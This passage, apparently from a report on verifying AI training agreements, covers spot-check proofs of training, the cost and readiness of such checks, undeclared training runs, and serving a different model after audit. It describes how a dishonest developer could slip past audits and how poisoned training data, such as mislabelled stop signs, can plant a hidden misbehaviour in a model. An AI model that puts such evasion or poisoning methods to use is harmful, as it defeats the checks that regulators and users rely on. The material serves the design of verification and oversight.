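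Limits on computing power are easier to check if any extra training happens on machines the auditor is watching. If a developer uses twice as much data as it declared, half of the examples aren't in the commitment, and seven random checks have a 99% chance of finding one. Extra training steps also produce extra network traffic, which the auditor's device can count. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000. The checks would almost certainly miss a single swap of weights.

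Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Nobody has made a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this their riskiest milestone and say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They also need a device that can hash traffic at 400 gigabits a second and a reliable way to match that traffic to the model's numbers. They think a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

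The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which frontier developers use. GPUs make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size. Such an error could make an honest developer fail a check, and a dishonest developer could blame hardware for a deliberate change.

Proving an entire frontier training run still seems impractical, as the earlier analyses concluded. The proposal makes a reasonable case that spot checks could become affordable for one type of training, but its main cost figures are estimates for a system that nobody has built.

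### Undeclared runs, bad data and swapped models

An agreement to limit training would also have to deal with runs that nobody declares. A developer could give an auditor valid proofs about one data centre while training a larger model in another. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, so they combine declared records with site visits and environmental sampling. For AI, governments would need a way to track chips and find large data centres. Proofs could then help show what the known machines were doing.

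Committed data can also be wrong. If a hospital labels 40 cancerous scans as healthy, a valid proof of training shows that the model learned from exactly those labels. An attacker could add photos of stop signs with yellow stickers, all labeled "speed limit", and the model might learn to misread such signs. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that ZkAudit doesn't protect against this kind of attack. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that research on proofs of training generally assumes the data is authentic.

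After the audit, the company could serve a different model. South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge individual replies. The company would then have to prove that a model with the audited hash produced the challenged reply.

The hash has to be computed from the version that users receive, including any changes made to save money. If the company compresses the weights to 4 bits after passing the audit, it can't use the old score for the compressed model, even if the two models nearly always give the same answers. It has to commit to the compressed weights and run the test again.
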